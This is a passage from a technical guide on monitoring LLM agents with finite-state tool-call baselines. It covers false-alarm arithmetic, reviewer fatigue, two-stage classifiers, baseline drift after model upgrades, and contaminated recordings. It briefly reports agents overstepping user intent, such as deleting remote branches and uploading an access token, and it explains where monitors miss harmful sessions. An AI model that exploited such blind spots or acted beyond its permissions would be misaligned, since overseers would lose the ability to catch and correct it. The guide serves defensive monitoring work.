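The results for Praetor, TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard come from preprints in which the researchers tested their own systems, mostly on simulated tasks. None of the three appears to have been independently replicated. Abbasi and colleagues come closest to an outside check of the field, but they tested their own simple detectors, a reimplementation of one published design and a released monitor prompt. Dang wanted to compare Praetor with Trajectory Guard but couldn't readily obtain Trajectory Guard's code or trained model.

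Outside tests of a monitor can give very different results from its developers' tests. According to Dang, Aegis's developers reported that it blocked nearly 100% of attacks in their tests, but 12.8% got past it in Dang's. Dang had a competing system to promote, so that result needs checking too.

The audit by Abbasi and colleagues also shows that most evaluations bear little resemblance to real use. Where the test data mixed normal and harmful sessions, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the sessions, and no evaluation varied that share. Six of the eleven evaluations included no test on data from a second source.

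Their own experiments suggest that a second source matters. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic set of agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo. The detectors ranked hijacked sessions above normal ones about as often as chance would, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them scored 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. This failure to transfer matters less for a finite-state baseline, which an operator builds from a single agent and has no reason to move to another. But a high score on somebody else's benchmark is still weak evidence of how well a monitor will work on the operator's own agent.

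### Watching live sessions without blocking

The fifth step is to run the monitor on the agent's live sessions, where it records each call it would have blocked but lets the call through. A reviewer then marks each record as a false alarm or a real problem. The trial should last long enough to include work that happens only at the end of a week or a month.

The operator can calculate in advance how many sessions the test needs. To be 95% confident that the monitor would wrongly block a call in fewer than 1% of sessions, the operator needs 299 sessions without a false alarm, or 473 with one. The calculation is one-sided because only the upper limit matters. Every time the operator changes the model to remove a false alarm, the count must restart with new sessions.

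A trial without blocking can't show how the agent would respond to a block. In Dang's 100 normal test sessions, Praetor blocked 12 calls, but only two tasks failed, presumably because the agent often found another way to finish the task. The operator can estimate how many tasks would fail by replaying the flagged ones in the sandbox with blocking switched on.

The trial also gives little information about missed attacks, because most live sessions are harmless and reviewers see only the flagged ones. Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged sessions. If they read 200 and find nothing wrong, up to 1.8% of unflagged sessions could still be harmful, so the sandbox tests remain the main evidence on missed attacks.

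Dang suggests recording about 5,000 sessions, ten times the number in the experiments, before turning on strict blocking. An operator with fewer sessions can still turn it on for one type of call at a time, starting with irreversible calls that caused no false alarms in the trial.

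## False alarms: how many to expect and how to reduce them

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 sessions a day and 5 of them are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful sessions and falsely flags 2% of normal ones raises about 4.5 true alerts and 200 false ones a day, so 2.2% of its alerts point to harmful sessions. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing each day's alerts would take 34 hours of work.

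Bayes' theorem gives the share for other rates:

share of alerts that are real = bd/(bd + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the share of sessions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With b = 0.05% and d = 90%:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4.5 | 2.2% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 4.5 | 18% |
| 0.045% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |

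Catching more of the harmful sessions hardly changes these shares. Even if the monitor with the 2% false-alarm rate caught all five, only 2.4% of its alerts would be real.

Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He assumed a small site that logs a million records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even with perfect detection, only two-thirds of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 records, and 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Axelsson doubted that even detectors with written rules could reach the lower rate and still catch most intrusions. He expected that security officers would learn to ignore an alarm that was usually false. He acknowledged that his intrusion figures were guesses, but the conclusion holds whenever harmful events are rare.

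Benchmarks rarely show this problem. In the mixed test sets that Abbasi and colleagues audited, harmful sessions were at least 330 times as common as in the example above. TraceAegis had a precision of 96.7% on the clinic's triage agent with DeepSeek-V3, in a test where half the sessions were abnormal. If only 5 in 10,000 sessions were harmful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 1.4%.

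### How small errors add up over a session

A small false-alarm rate per call can produce a much larger rate per session. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of normal calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a session of L calls is 1 − 0.999ᴸ. That chance is 0.4% for the support agent's four-call sessions, about 4.5% for a session of 45.6 calls (the average in AgentLogs), and 26% for a session of 300 calls.

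To limit false alarms to 0.2% of sessions that average 45.6 calls, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 23,000 calls. If false alarms cluster in a few odd sessions, they affect fewer sessions than this calculation suggests, so operators should measure the session rate directly instead of deriving it from the per-call rate.

### Rare paths and the size of the baseline

Legitimate paths missing from the recordings are probably the main cause of false alarms in a learned model. If a harmless transition occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance that all N recorded sessions lack it and the next session contains it is p(1 − p)ᴺ. This chance is highest, at about 0.37/N, when p ≈ 1/N, because common transitions are almost certain to be in the recordings and extremely rare ones seldom occur.

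With 400 recordings, each such transition causes a false alarm in at most 0.09% of new sessions. Twenty such transitions could together cause false alarms in up to 1.8% of new sessions. Using ten times as many recordings lowers both limits tenfold.

Dang's results for Praetor follow this pattern. With a corpus of 500 sessions, 400 of them for training, wrong blocks made 2.0% of normal tasks fail. With 5,000 sessions, that rate fell to 0.2%. A rate of 0.2% isn't possible with only 100 test sessions, so the test set must also have grown. If there were two failures in 1,000 sessions, the 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.7%.

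False alerts add to the workload even when the task succeeds. In the smaller test, Praetor blocked 12 calls, but only two tasks failed. If each block was in a different session, 12% of normal sessions raised an alert. If the larger corpus had the same ratio of six blocks per failed task, its 0.2% failure rate would correspond to alerts in about 1.2% of sessions. At 10,000 sessions a day, that would mean about 20 failed tasks and 120 false alerts.

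Dang attributes 65% of the 12 blocked calls to rare tool sequences and 35% to small changes in arguments. These can't be exact shares of 12, but the counts are probably about eight and four.

Using more recordings seems to weaken detection only slightly. The overall attack success rate was 2.6% with the larger corpus and 2.2% with the smaller one in structured workflows. An increase makes sense because extra recordings can add permitted transitions that an attacker can use. But in a separate test of attacks designed to exploit call order, success fell from 0.7% to 0% with the larger corpus. Dang made only 200 attempts of that kind, so one or two attacks could explain the drop.

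Filtering out rare transitions works against this remedy. If the operator keeps only transitions that occur in at least three sessions, the limit per transition rises from 0.37/N to about 1.4/N, nearly four times as high. The filter may still be worthwhile because it keeps a single odd session from changing the model, but the operator should expect the extra alarms.

The Good–Turing estimate works for transitions as well as data sources, so the recordings can also provide a rough forecast of how many new sessions will contain a transition that was never recorded. If five transitions each occur in only one of 500 recorded sessions, at most about 1% of new sessions should contain an unrecorded transition.

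### Reordering, retries and new arguments

The number of false alarms from harmless reordering depends on how much history the model keeps. A last-call model checks only pairs of neighbouring calls, so it accepts many new orders but also misses many deleted calls.

Cho and colleagues report a replay fitness of at least 0.997 on every dataset, but the false-alarm rate this implies depends on where in a trace the missing transitions fall. If they fall at random points, a trace with one loses half its fitness on average, so a fitness of 0.997 means that about 0.6% of normal traces contain one. If they all fall in the last tenth of a trace, the same fitness means about 6%. For an agent with 10,000 sessions a day, the first case would produce about 60 false alerts a day and the second about 600.

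Retries can cause false alarms when the recorded sessions contain no errors. Dang notes that repeated calls after errors form loops in Praetor's model, so Praetor accepts such retries later. But a sandbox with reliable tools produces few errors, and a brief outage at a real service could then make hundreds of sessions deviate from the model in the same way. An operator can avoid this by deliberately causing timeouts and failed calls while recording. The loops this adds to the model then need a limit on the number of calls.

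New argument values trigger the guards. When Dang replaced text in 10% to 50% of test sessions with paraphrases, the task failure rate rose to at most 4.2%, about double the original rate. The test covered new wording but not new names or file paths.

Another of Dang's results suggests that the text guards depend heavily on which sessions the operator records. He simulated an attacker who had seen 90% of the training sessions and tried to reconstruct the guards. For 85% of text arguments, the attacker's estimate of the average differed from the true average by more than the guard's radius. Dang presents this as an obstacle for attackers, but an operator whose recordings lack a similar 10% of normal sessions would also have misplaced guards. Such large shifts are hard to reconcile with only 12 blocked calls in 100 sessions, so this result is worth checking on other data.

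A changed agent also causes false alarms, and these need a different remedy, an updated baseline.

### Different runs of the same task

An unchanged agent may make a different sequence of tool calls each time it gets the same request. Yagubyan (2026) measured this in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* with 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email. Six language models did each task ten times, which gave 1,140 traces. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the language models.

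To compare the order of tools in two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits/length of the longer sequence

For the support agent, a ticket reply with a search and one without differ by one edit in five calls, so their similarity is 0.8. In the experiment, the average similarity was 0.87, and each model averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences per ten runs of a task. A baseline with one recording of each task would therefore miss some normal variants.

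Arguments varied more, with an average consistency of 0.69. This score is the share of name-value pairs that two runs have in common at each step. It counts "Alice" and "alice" as different, and it falls to zero at any step where the runs call different tools, so differences in tool order can lower it too. Yagubyan found no clear relationship between argument consistency and success (r = 0.12, p = 0.31). An exact-match guard on free text would therefore raise many alarms that don't indicate failure.

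In the half of the model and task combinations with more consistent tool order, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Yagubyan concludes that a run that departs from a reference sequence is more likely to fail. But this compares groups of runs, so it doesn't show that the unusual runs within a group are the ones that fail. Even in the less consistent half, most runs were correct, so alerting on every departure would often produce false alarms.

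Yagubyan also recommends checking only the first two calls, because 60% of differences between runs began there. But even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, which left few later calls where runs could start to differ. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that make dozens of calls.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agreement between repeated runs predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 across three models, which is better than chance but far too weak to justify blocking calls. Measuring agreement also requires repeating the session, which an operator can't safely do if the session sends emails or issues refunds.

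Real agents may vary more than those in Yagubyan's test, because real tools return changing results. But newer language models may be more consistent than the six tested, which all date from 2025 or earlier. Yagubyan also ran them at a temperature of 1.0, a common default that allows more randomness than lower settings.

### The work of reviewing alerts

Snowflake, a data-platform company, has published a rare count of what reviewers find. Its detector works differently from a finite-state monitor: it uses language models to reconstruct an agent's goals, decisions and actions, and it looks mainly for people who misuse agents for cyberattacks. Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in internal data:

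| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

The reviewers thus read about 29 sessions for each confirmed detection, which would take about seven hours at 15 minutes per session. Most of the authorised sessions involved tasks that resemble attacks, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. To recognise these sessions as authorised, reviewers needed the original request, proof of authorisation and the outcome. A trace of tool names contains none of this information.

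Snowflake warns that these figures don't measure accuracy in production. It doesn't report how many sessions the detector examined in total, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate. The review also didn't cover missed attacks.

A survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, points to similar difficulties. According to IT Brew, 43.6% of 525 security staff at organisations with more than 1,000 employees had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity were the most common obstacles to wider use of baselines. Just over half of respondents said their organisations typically took at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly of any kind. These are opinions collected by a vendor, so they show that the problem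 is familiar but don't measure how large it is.

Too many alerts also make reviewers less careful. Hyrax describes a test by Anthropic in which people approved or rejected an agent's commands. They blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier's block rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

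Anthropic was testing its own product, and approving prompts during other work differs from investigating security alerts. Still, if reviewers recognised only 5% of real problems, a monitor that detected 90% of harmful sessions would lead to action in only 4.5% of them.

### Grouping steps and separating tasks

Grouping interchangeable tools under one symbol removes alarms caused by harmless substitutions and changes of order, but it can also hide an important difference. Suppose the support agent's operator replaces `search_kb` and `read_customer_record` with one symbol, `look_up`, because both only read data. A session in which the agent reads a ticket, opens a customer's record, writes a summary and sends an email then produces the same symbol sequence as the 30 recorded sessions with a knowledge-base search. The original model rejected that session at its second call, but the new one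 accepts it. Adding more history to the states wouldn't help, because the sequences are identical. It is safer to group only tools that reach equally sensitive data and have the same effects.

Separate baselines for each task have the opposite trade-off. They can improve detection, as with the support agent's file updates, but each is built from fewer recordings. If an operator splits 5,000 sessions evenly among ten tasks, each model learns from 500. The limit on false alarms then rises tenfold for a rare transition common to all the tasks, such as a retry after a timeout.

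One solution is to learn harmless shared transitions from all the sessions together and add them to every task's model. Transitions that send or change data should stay specific to each task, because sharing them would lose the gain in detection from having separate models.

Tasks also differ in how much tolerance they need. In Yagubyan's study, tool-order similarity was 0.79 for ambiguous requests and 0.89 for the rest. An operator could loosen limits only for ambiguous requests, but an attacker might then target those. Clearer instructions might reduce false alarms without weakening detection. Yagubyan recommends clarifying instructions before changing the model, but the study compared different tasks rather than clear and ambiguous versions of the same task, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

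### Two-stage review

A two-stage review follows a check that takes little compute with a more careful one, as Google's anomaly detection does. Anthropic uses this approach in Claude Code's auto mode, where model-based classifiers approve or block actions in place of the user. One aim is to stop the agent from going beyond what the user wanted. Agents have done this in the past by deleting remote code branches and uploading an engineer's access token.

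In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast filter examines each action, and a slower classifier checks the flagged ones by reasoning about their context. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's tests, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while both stages together flagged 0.4%. The filter alone missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that both stages together missed 17% of the overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

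The careful check therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the share of missed overeager actions. To see what this means at a low base rate, suppose the same percentages applied to whole sessions:

| 10,000 sessions, 5 harmful | False alerts a day | Harmful sessions missed a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 850 | 0.33 | 0.5% |
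| Both stages | 40 | 0.85 | 9.4% |

The second stage would prevent 810 false alerts a day but cause about one more missed session every two days. That is a good trade for most operators, though perhaps not for one whose agent moves large sums of money. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%.

The measured rates are per call, so the chance of a false alarm still grows with the number of calls in a session. If the classifier examined every call in a 45.6-call session and its errors were independent, a 0.4% error rate would interrupt about 17% of normal sessions.

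A finite-state monitor could be the fast filter, but a harmful session that conforms to the model would never reach the second stage. Dang also suggests that a language model could group blocked calls, so an analyst reads one summary instead of hundreds of logs. Grouping saves time when many alerts share a cause, but the analyst should still check separately any call with an unusual recipient or amount.

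### Requiring several signals

An operator can also wait for more evidence before acting. Acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, and *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative.

Suppose two independent checks each detect 90% of harmful sessions and falsely flag 2% of normal ones. If an alert requires both checks to flag a session, the false alarm rate falls to 0.04% and the detection rate to 81%. In the example with 10,000 sessions, that gives about four true alerts and four false ones a day.

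In practice, checks are seldom independent, because a rare but legitimate task can both deviate from the usual order and exceed a call limit. If a quarter of one check's false alarms also trigger the other, about 50 false alerts a day remain, and only 7.5% of alerts are real. Detection can also fall by more than 9 points, since a single email to the wrong address may trigger only the argument guard.

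The operator can instead require two flagged calls in the same session before raising an alert. If each call independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, this lowers the false-alarm rate for a 45.6-call session from 4.5% to about 0.1%. One unfamiliar call can produce two missing transitions, before and after it, so the monitor should count these as a single signal. The rule would miss every attack that needs only one unusual call, and in other attacks the first harmful call would run before the alert. It therefore suits searches and other reversible calls better than payments or deletions.

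Combining Praetor with Aegis can increase false alarms, because either system can block a call. The combination stopped more attacks than Praetor alone, but Dang gives no task failure rate for it. If Aegis, like Praetor, caused 2% of normal tasks to fail, and the failures were independent, the combined rate would be almost 4%.

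## Keeping the baseline current as the agent changes

A baseline describes the agent as it was during the recordings. When the agent changes for good reasons, the monitor starts to flag legitimate sessions. Some limits may also become too loose, which is harder to notice because it raises no alarms. The remedy for this baseline drift depends on what has changed.

### What changes and how it shows

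| What changes | Baselines it disturbs | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | call counts, transition frequencies, wording of arguments | a step on the day of the switch |
| Prompt | order of calls, session shape | a step, often in only a few transitions |
| Tools | symbols, transitions, argument guards | a burst of one new transition |
| Data sources | data-source set, guards on paths and addresses | a burst of accesses to one new source |
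| Users' tasks | mix of session shapes, transition frequencies | a slow slide with no release date |

Suppose developers rename the support agent's `search_kb` to `search_help`. About 30% of sessions then deviate at their second call, always with the same new transition. If the tool still does the same thing, the operator can fix this by mapping the new name to the old symbol, without recording new sessions.

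Smaller edits to a tool can also change how the agent uses it. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies seemingly harmless changes such as renamed parameters, revised descriptions and longer tool lists. An automatic validator could detect all but 2 of the 67 failures they caused in the paper's main tests. A sudden rise in invalid calls is therefore a useful early sign that an interface has changed.

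A shift in users' tasks is harder to spot. If file updates gradually rise from 10% to 25% of the support agent's sessions, every session still conforms to the model, but the average surprise per session rises from 0.47 to 0.76 bits because the model still gives file updates a low probability. A weekly average would show this better than alerts on single calls, since Shavit's detectors caught at most 15% of the calls affected by gradual change.

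### Upgrading the language model

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compares successive language models on the same 110 software-repair tasks, with the same surrounding software. The table shows some of the results. The command `sed -n` prints selected lines of a file, and `pytest -q` runs tests with less output.

| Language model | Tool calls per run | Calls that read files | Reads that use `sed -n` | Tests that use `pytest -q` |
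|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 32.3% | 6.9% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8 | 28.4% | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.2 | 25.8% | 61.0% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 | 27.8% | 57.7% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 | 29.2% | 53.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 24.2 | 26.4% | 87.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 | 30.3% | 76.4% | 99.4% |

An operator who skipped from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 would see almost no change in call counts, although the agent now reads files quite differently. If the finite-state model uses one symbol per shell command, the upgrade would produce many new transitions around `sed`, but much of this change would disappear if all file reads shared a single symbol.

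The GPT results show how a limit can become too loose. A limit of 60 calls is about 2.5 times the average for GPT-5.5 but 4.7 times the average for GPT-5.6 Sol. A runaway GPT-5.6 Sol session would therefore get much further above normal before the monitor flagged it.

Changing an agent's settings can alter its normal sessions, just as changing its version can. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from the lowest to the highest level, the average number of calls rose from 31.3 to 54.4. The share of runs that inspected the changed files after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%, so the typical end of a session changed too. All these figures come from one benchmark, and other kinds of agent may change more or less.

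Retraining can change an agent's behavior even more abruptly. *FrogNano* (2026) describes the training of a small coding agent whose share of tool-using steps with several calls fell from 41.48% to 0.16% between two training rounds. If an operator sorts simultaneous calls alphabetically, such a change would reveal the agent's own call order for the first time and produce new transitions, even if the agent did the same work.

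### One finite-state model for four language models

Cho and colleagues built a finite-state model from the tau2-bench runs of four LLMs (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini). Its replay fitness was 1.000 on each LLM's runs, which makes upgrades look safe.

But an operator planning an upgrade has a baseline without any runs of the new LLM. Cho and colleagues also tested this case by building a model from one LLM's runs and replaying another's:

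| Task set | Fitness on the same LLM | Fitness on another LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Retail | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Telecom | 1.000 | 0.990 |

A run can lose at most all of its fitness, so at least 3.8% of the airline runs reached a missing transition. If the missing transitions fell at random points, the share would be about 7.6%, or 760 flagged sessions a day for an agent that handles 10,000 sessions a day. These results also conflict with the paper's statement that the LLMs differ only in transition probabilities.

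Even perfect fitness wouldn't show that two LLMs behave alike. Suppose a new LLM makes the support agent search in 54 of 90 ticket sessions, up from 30. The finite-state model accepts every session from both versions because it already allows a search after `read_ticket`. Cho and colleagues found signs that such differences affect the scores. The average AUROC for predicting failure fell from 0.877 on the same LLM to 0.786 on another.

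A harmful change can fit the model just as well. If the new LLM emailed the customer's record in 5 of 10 file updates, the last-call model would still have a fitness of 1.000.

### Changes that nobody announces

The operator may not know when the language model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same general API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

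A dated model name is safer, but the model behind it may still change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports eight runs of the same experiment with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` in May 2026 and eight more in June. An effect that averaged 1.176 in May was exactly zero in every June run. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros.

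*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) also suggests a silent change as the reason a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. This evidence is weaker, since language models can give different answers to the same request without any update.

The last two cases didn't measure the order of tool calls, but they are still a good reason to run a fixed set of test tasks every week, even when the logged version hasn't changed. If the results change suddenly, the operator can investigate before updating the baseline.

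### Replacing a fifth of the tools

Dang simulated a larger change by replacing a random 20% of an agent's tools. With the old baseline, Praetor's incorrect blocks caused 24.0% of legitimate tasks to fail. Updating the baseline once with 350 approved sequences reduced this to 3.8%, still nearly twice the 2.0% in Dang's main test.

In Dang's procedure, a person reviews each blocked call and adds the legitimate ones to a queue. A scheduled job, which might run nightly, then adds the approved sequences to the model without reprocessing all the old recordings. Praetor stays in service during the update.

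Dang estimates that the review would take 8.75 analyst-hours, or 90 seconds per sequence. That may be enough when the same new tool appears in dozens of similar sequences, but it is little time to decide whether an unfamiliar email or database query was legitimate. At ten minutes per sequence, the review would take 58 hours.

The experiment mainly tests new symbols, because Praetor blocks any tool missing from its baseline, whatever the order of calls. A new prompt or language model could instead change the order of familiar tools, and those changes may be harder to judge. Dang doesn't report an attack success rate for the updated model, so the result doesn't show whether the 350 additions made attacks easier.

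### An update procedure

The following procedure separates a change in the agent from a change in what the monitor permits:

1. Give each baseline a version number linked to the agent's language model, reasoning effort, prompt, tool definitions and surrounding software.
2. Run the new agent in a sandbox before release.
3. Replay old, new and known harmful sessions through both the current and the proposed baseline.
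4. Compare transition frequencies using a test and limits chosen in advance.
5. Have a person approve every addition.
6. Retire paths that the new version no longer needs.
7. Keep the previous agent and its baseline together so that both can be restored.

The version record should also include the rules that turn calls into symbols and the small language model that any text guards use. Dang warns that replacing that model invalidates all the stored text values, so the operator must relearn the guards even if the agent is unchanged.

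*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of tests whenever the model, the prompt or the document collection changes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying LLM systems, adds a fresh set of tests to reflect current use. FrogNano shows why both sets matter. The agent opened with a search for TypeScript files in 82.27% of cases on task descriptions from its training data, but in only 4% of evaluation runs.

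The replay in step 3 should give these results:

| Sessions | Current baseline | Proposed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Old normal sessions | conform | conform, except on deliberately retired paths |
| New normal sessions | deviate where the agent has changed | conform |
| Known harmful sessions | deviate | deviate |

The operator should hold out some of the new normal sessions for this replay. The last row is easy to forget, but it matters because an update that removes every false alarm may also allow a harmful sequence that the old baseline rejected.

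*RADE* defines a simple measure of change between versions t and t + 1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

In *RADE*, x is a request and g gives the kind of outcome, such as an answer or an escalation to a person. For the replay, x can be a recorded session and g the baseline's verdict. If the two baselines disagree on 12 of 400 sessions, D is 3%, and those 12 are the ones to inspect. The measure doesn't show which verdict is right, and it misses changes that leave the verdict the same.

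### Comparing transition frequencies

A chi-squared test can show whether two versions choose the next call at different rates. For the support agent with more frequent searches, the counts after `read_ticket` are:

| Version | `search_kb` | `write_summary` |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | 60 |
| New | 54 | 36 |

If both versions searched equally often, the expected counts would be 42 searches and 48 summaries in each row. With O for the observed counts and E for the expected ones:

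χ² = Σ(O − E)²/E = 2 × 12²/42 + 2 × 12²/48 ≈ 12.9

A value this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000, so the versions almost certainly differ. The difference may be good if the extra searches lead to better replies.

An operator who tests many states will find some differences by chance. With 25 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false difference is 72%. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests lowers the limit to 0.2% per state, and the result above still meets that limit. A minimum difference, such as five percentage points, is also useful because with enough sessions even a trivial change becomes statistically significant.

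The chi-squared calculation assumes that visits to a state are independent. This assumption holds for the support agent, which reads one ticket per session, but not for a coding agent that visits the same state 20 times in one run. There, the operator can shuffle the version labels among whole sessions several thousand times and recalculate χ² each time. The share of shuffled values at least as large as the observed value replaces the usual p-value.

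Comparing the old version with itself shows how much variation to expect. Badertdinov and Golubev did this by splitting each agent's repeated runs in half. The halves differed on at least one of six measures in 30.5% of comparisons, but on three or more in only 0.78%. They also compared 60 pairs of agents that used different language models in the same software and solved nearly the same share of tasks. Of these pairs, 96.7% differed on three or more measures, so an unchanged success rate is poor evidence that the old baseline still fits.

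*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a much stricter test that requires an agent to call the same tools in the same order as in a stored run. This test suits fixed procedures, but the variation in Yagubyan's repeated runs suggests that most agents would sometimes fail it even when they haven't been updated.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few runs to decide. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. Detecting a change in transition frequencies can require more data. With the same error rates, detecting a rise from 33% to 43% in how often a search follows `read_ticket` would take roughly 500 visits to `read_ticket` from each version.

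Bhardwaj reduces the cost by turning each trace into a short list of features and comparing all the features at once with Hotelling's T², a test related to the Mahalanobis distance. He reports that it detected 86% of behavioural regressions, while a comparison of success rates detected none. He tested his own system, so the figures need independent confirmation. The combined test also doesn't identify the transition that changed, which a reviewer needs to know.

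### Approving, retiring and rolling back

For each proposed transition, the reviewer should see the number of sessions that contain it, a few complete examples and the effect of the call. It's better to approve the transition and its argument guard separately. If a legitimate refund of 500 follows a new path, the reviewer may want to allow the path but keep the usual limit of 84.

An approved path can still disappear from the model. If the nightly update in Dang's system applies the usual threshold of three visits, it will delete a state the agent has visited only once or twice. The update needs an exception for rare paths that a person has approved.

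Dang's update procedure keeps the rest of the model unchanged and has no step for retiring old paths, so the baseline grows with every release and gives an attacker more sequences to use. Maintainers can remove transitions to a deleted tool immediately, so that a future tool with the same name doesn't inherit its permissions.

The operator should wait longer before deleting other unused paths, because a rare but legitimate transition can be absent from hundreds of sessions, and a year-end procedure may be absent for eleven months. The operator can first require a person's approval for calls on an unused path, then delete the path later if nobody needs it.

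During a gradual release, some sessions run on the old agent and some on the new one, so each session should be checked against the baseline for its own version. A merged baseline would accept every transition from either version, including sequences that combine them in ways neither agent normally does. A rollback should also restore the old baseline, because the old agent may fail tasks under the new one.

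### The dilemma of automatic updates

Automatic updates save the work of reviewing hundreds of sequences, but they can add misbehaviour to the baseline. Suppose a monitor only sends alerts, and every night it adds any transition that occurred in at least three sessions. If an attacker makes the support agent email a customer record in each of three sessions, the monitor adds that transition at the next update, and later emails like these raise no alert.

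Blocking prevents this only if the update ignores blocked calls. Even then, argument guards can widen gradually. With a recorded maximum refund of 80, Praetor's guard accepts refunds of up to 84. If an automatic update added a refund of 84 to the baseline, the limit would rise to 88.20. After 15 such updates, the recorded maximum would be 166, although no refund had exceeded the limit at the time. Dang's procedure avoids this problem by adding only events that a person has approved.

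Rolling averages have a similar weakness. Suppose an agent's daily calls grow by 1% a day, and the monitor compares each day's count with the average of the previous 30 days. Each day's count is always about 16% above that average, so an alert set at 30% above the average never triggers. After 90 days, the agent makes 2.4 times as many calls as at the start.

The operator can catch slow changes by keeping a frozen copy of the first approved baseline and comparing every update with both that copy and the latest version. If reviewing every addition takes too long, the operator could automatically approve repeated reads of harmless data and still have a person review new emails, payments and deletions. Automatic approval may let a harmful addition through, but so may reviewers who approve hundreds of similar ones.

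### When the first recordings weren't clean

The original recordings may already include misbehaviour. If 5 in 10,000 sessions are harmful, 693 independent recordings have a 29% chance of containing at least one. With 5,000 recordings, the chance is 92%. Recording more sessions reduces false alarms from rare paths but makes contamination more likely. Requiring each transition to appear in at least two sessions filters out isolated incidents, but not an attack that succeeded repeatedly.

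Dang assumes that all training sessions are benign, and Praetor's guarantees don't cover deliberate contamination. He recommends recording in a sandbox with prepared prompts, away from untrusted data. This makes the recordings much harder to attack, but the prepared prompts may leave out legitimate requests from real users. An operator can start with sandbox recordings and add live sessions only after reviewing the new transitions they would add to the model.

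Reviewing the whole model is sometimes practical. The support agent has nine transitions, which a person could read in a few minutes. Dang's customer-service model has 620, which would take 15.5 hours to review at 90 seconds each. For a model that size, reviewers could start with the transitions that send data, change permissions or spend money.

A written policy is a reference that doesn't depend on the recordings. Help Net Security's *Praxen* describes an open-source tool that compares an agent's code, settings and logs with a document listing its mission, permitted tools and forbidden actions. The tool runs before deployment and again at each release. It could catch harmful behavior already present in the first recordings if the policy forbids it and the evidence shows it. But a coding agent does the analysis, so repeated runs can produce different findings. Steve Wilson of Exabeam, the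 company behind the tool, recommends running it several times and reviewing all the important findings when the result matters.

Operators will discover some contamination only after an incident, so they should store the identifiers of the sessions that support each transition and argument guard. If one of those sessions turns out to have been harmful, the operator can remove it, rebuild the baseline and check which later sessions relied on the permissions it added.

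## What a conforming session can hide

A session can fit an up-to-date baseline at every step and still do harm. The finite-state model checks which calls an agent makes and in what order, so it misses problems that lie elsewhere:

| Blind spot | Example | Check that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | a triage agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department | rules that compare values across calls, or review by a language model |
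| Too much of a permitted action | a support agent reads 100 tickets in one session | limits on calls and on records returned |
| Action inside a general tool | a script uploads a file while the trace shows only `bash` | sandbox restrictions and connection logs |
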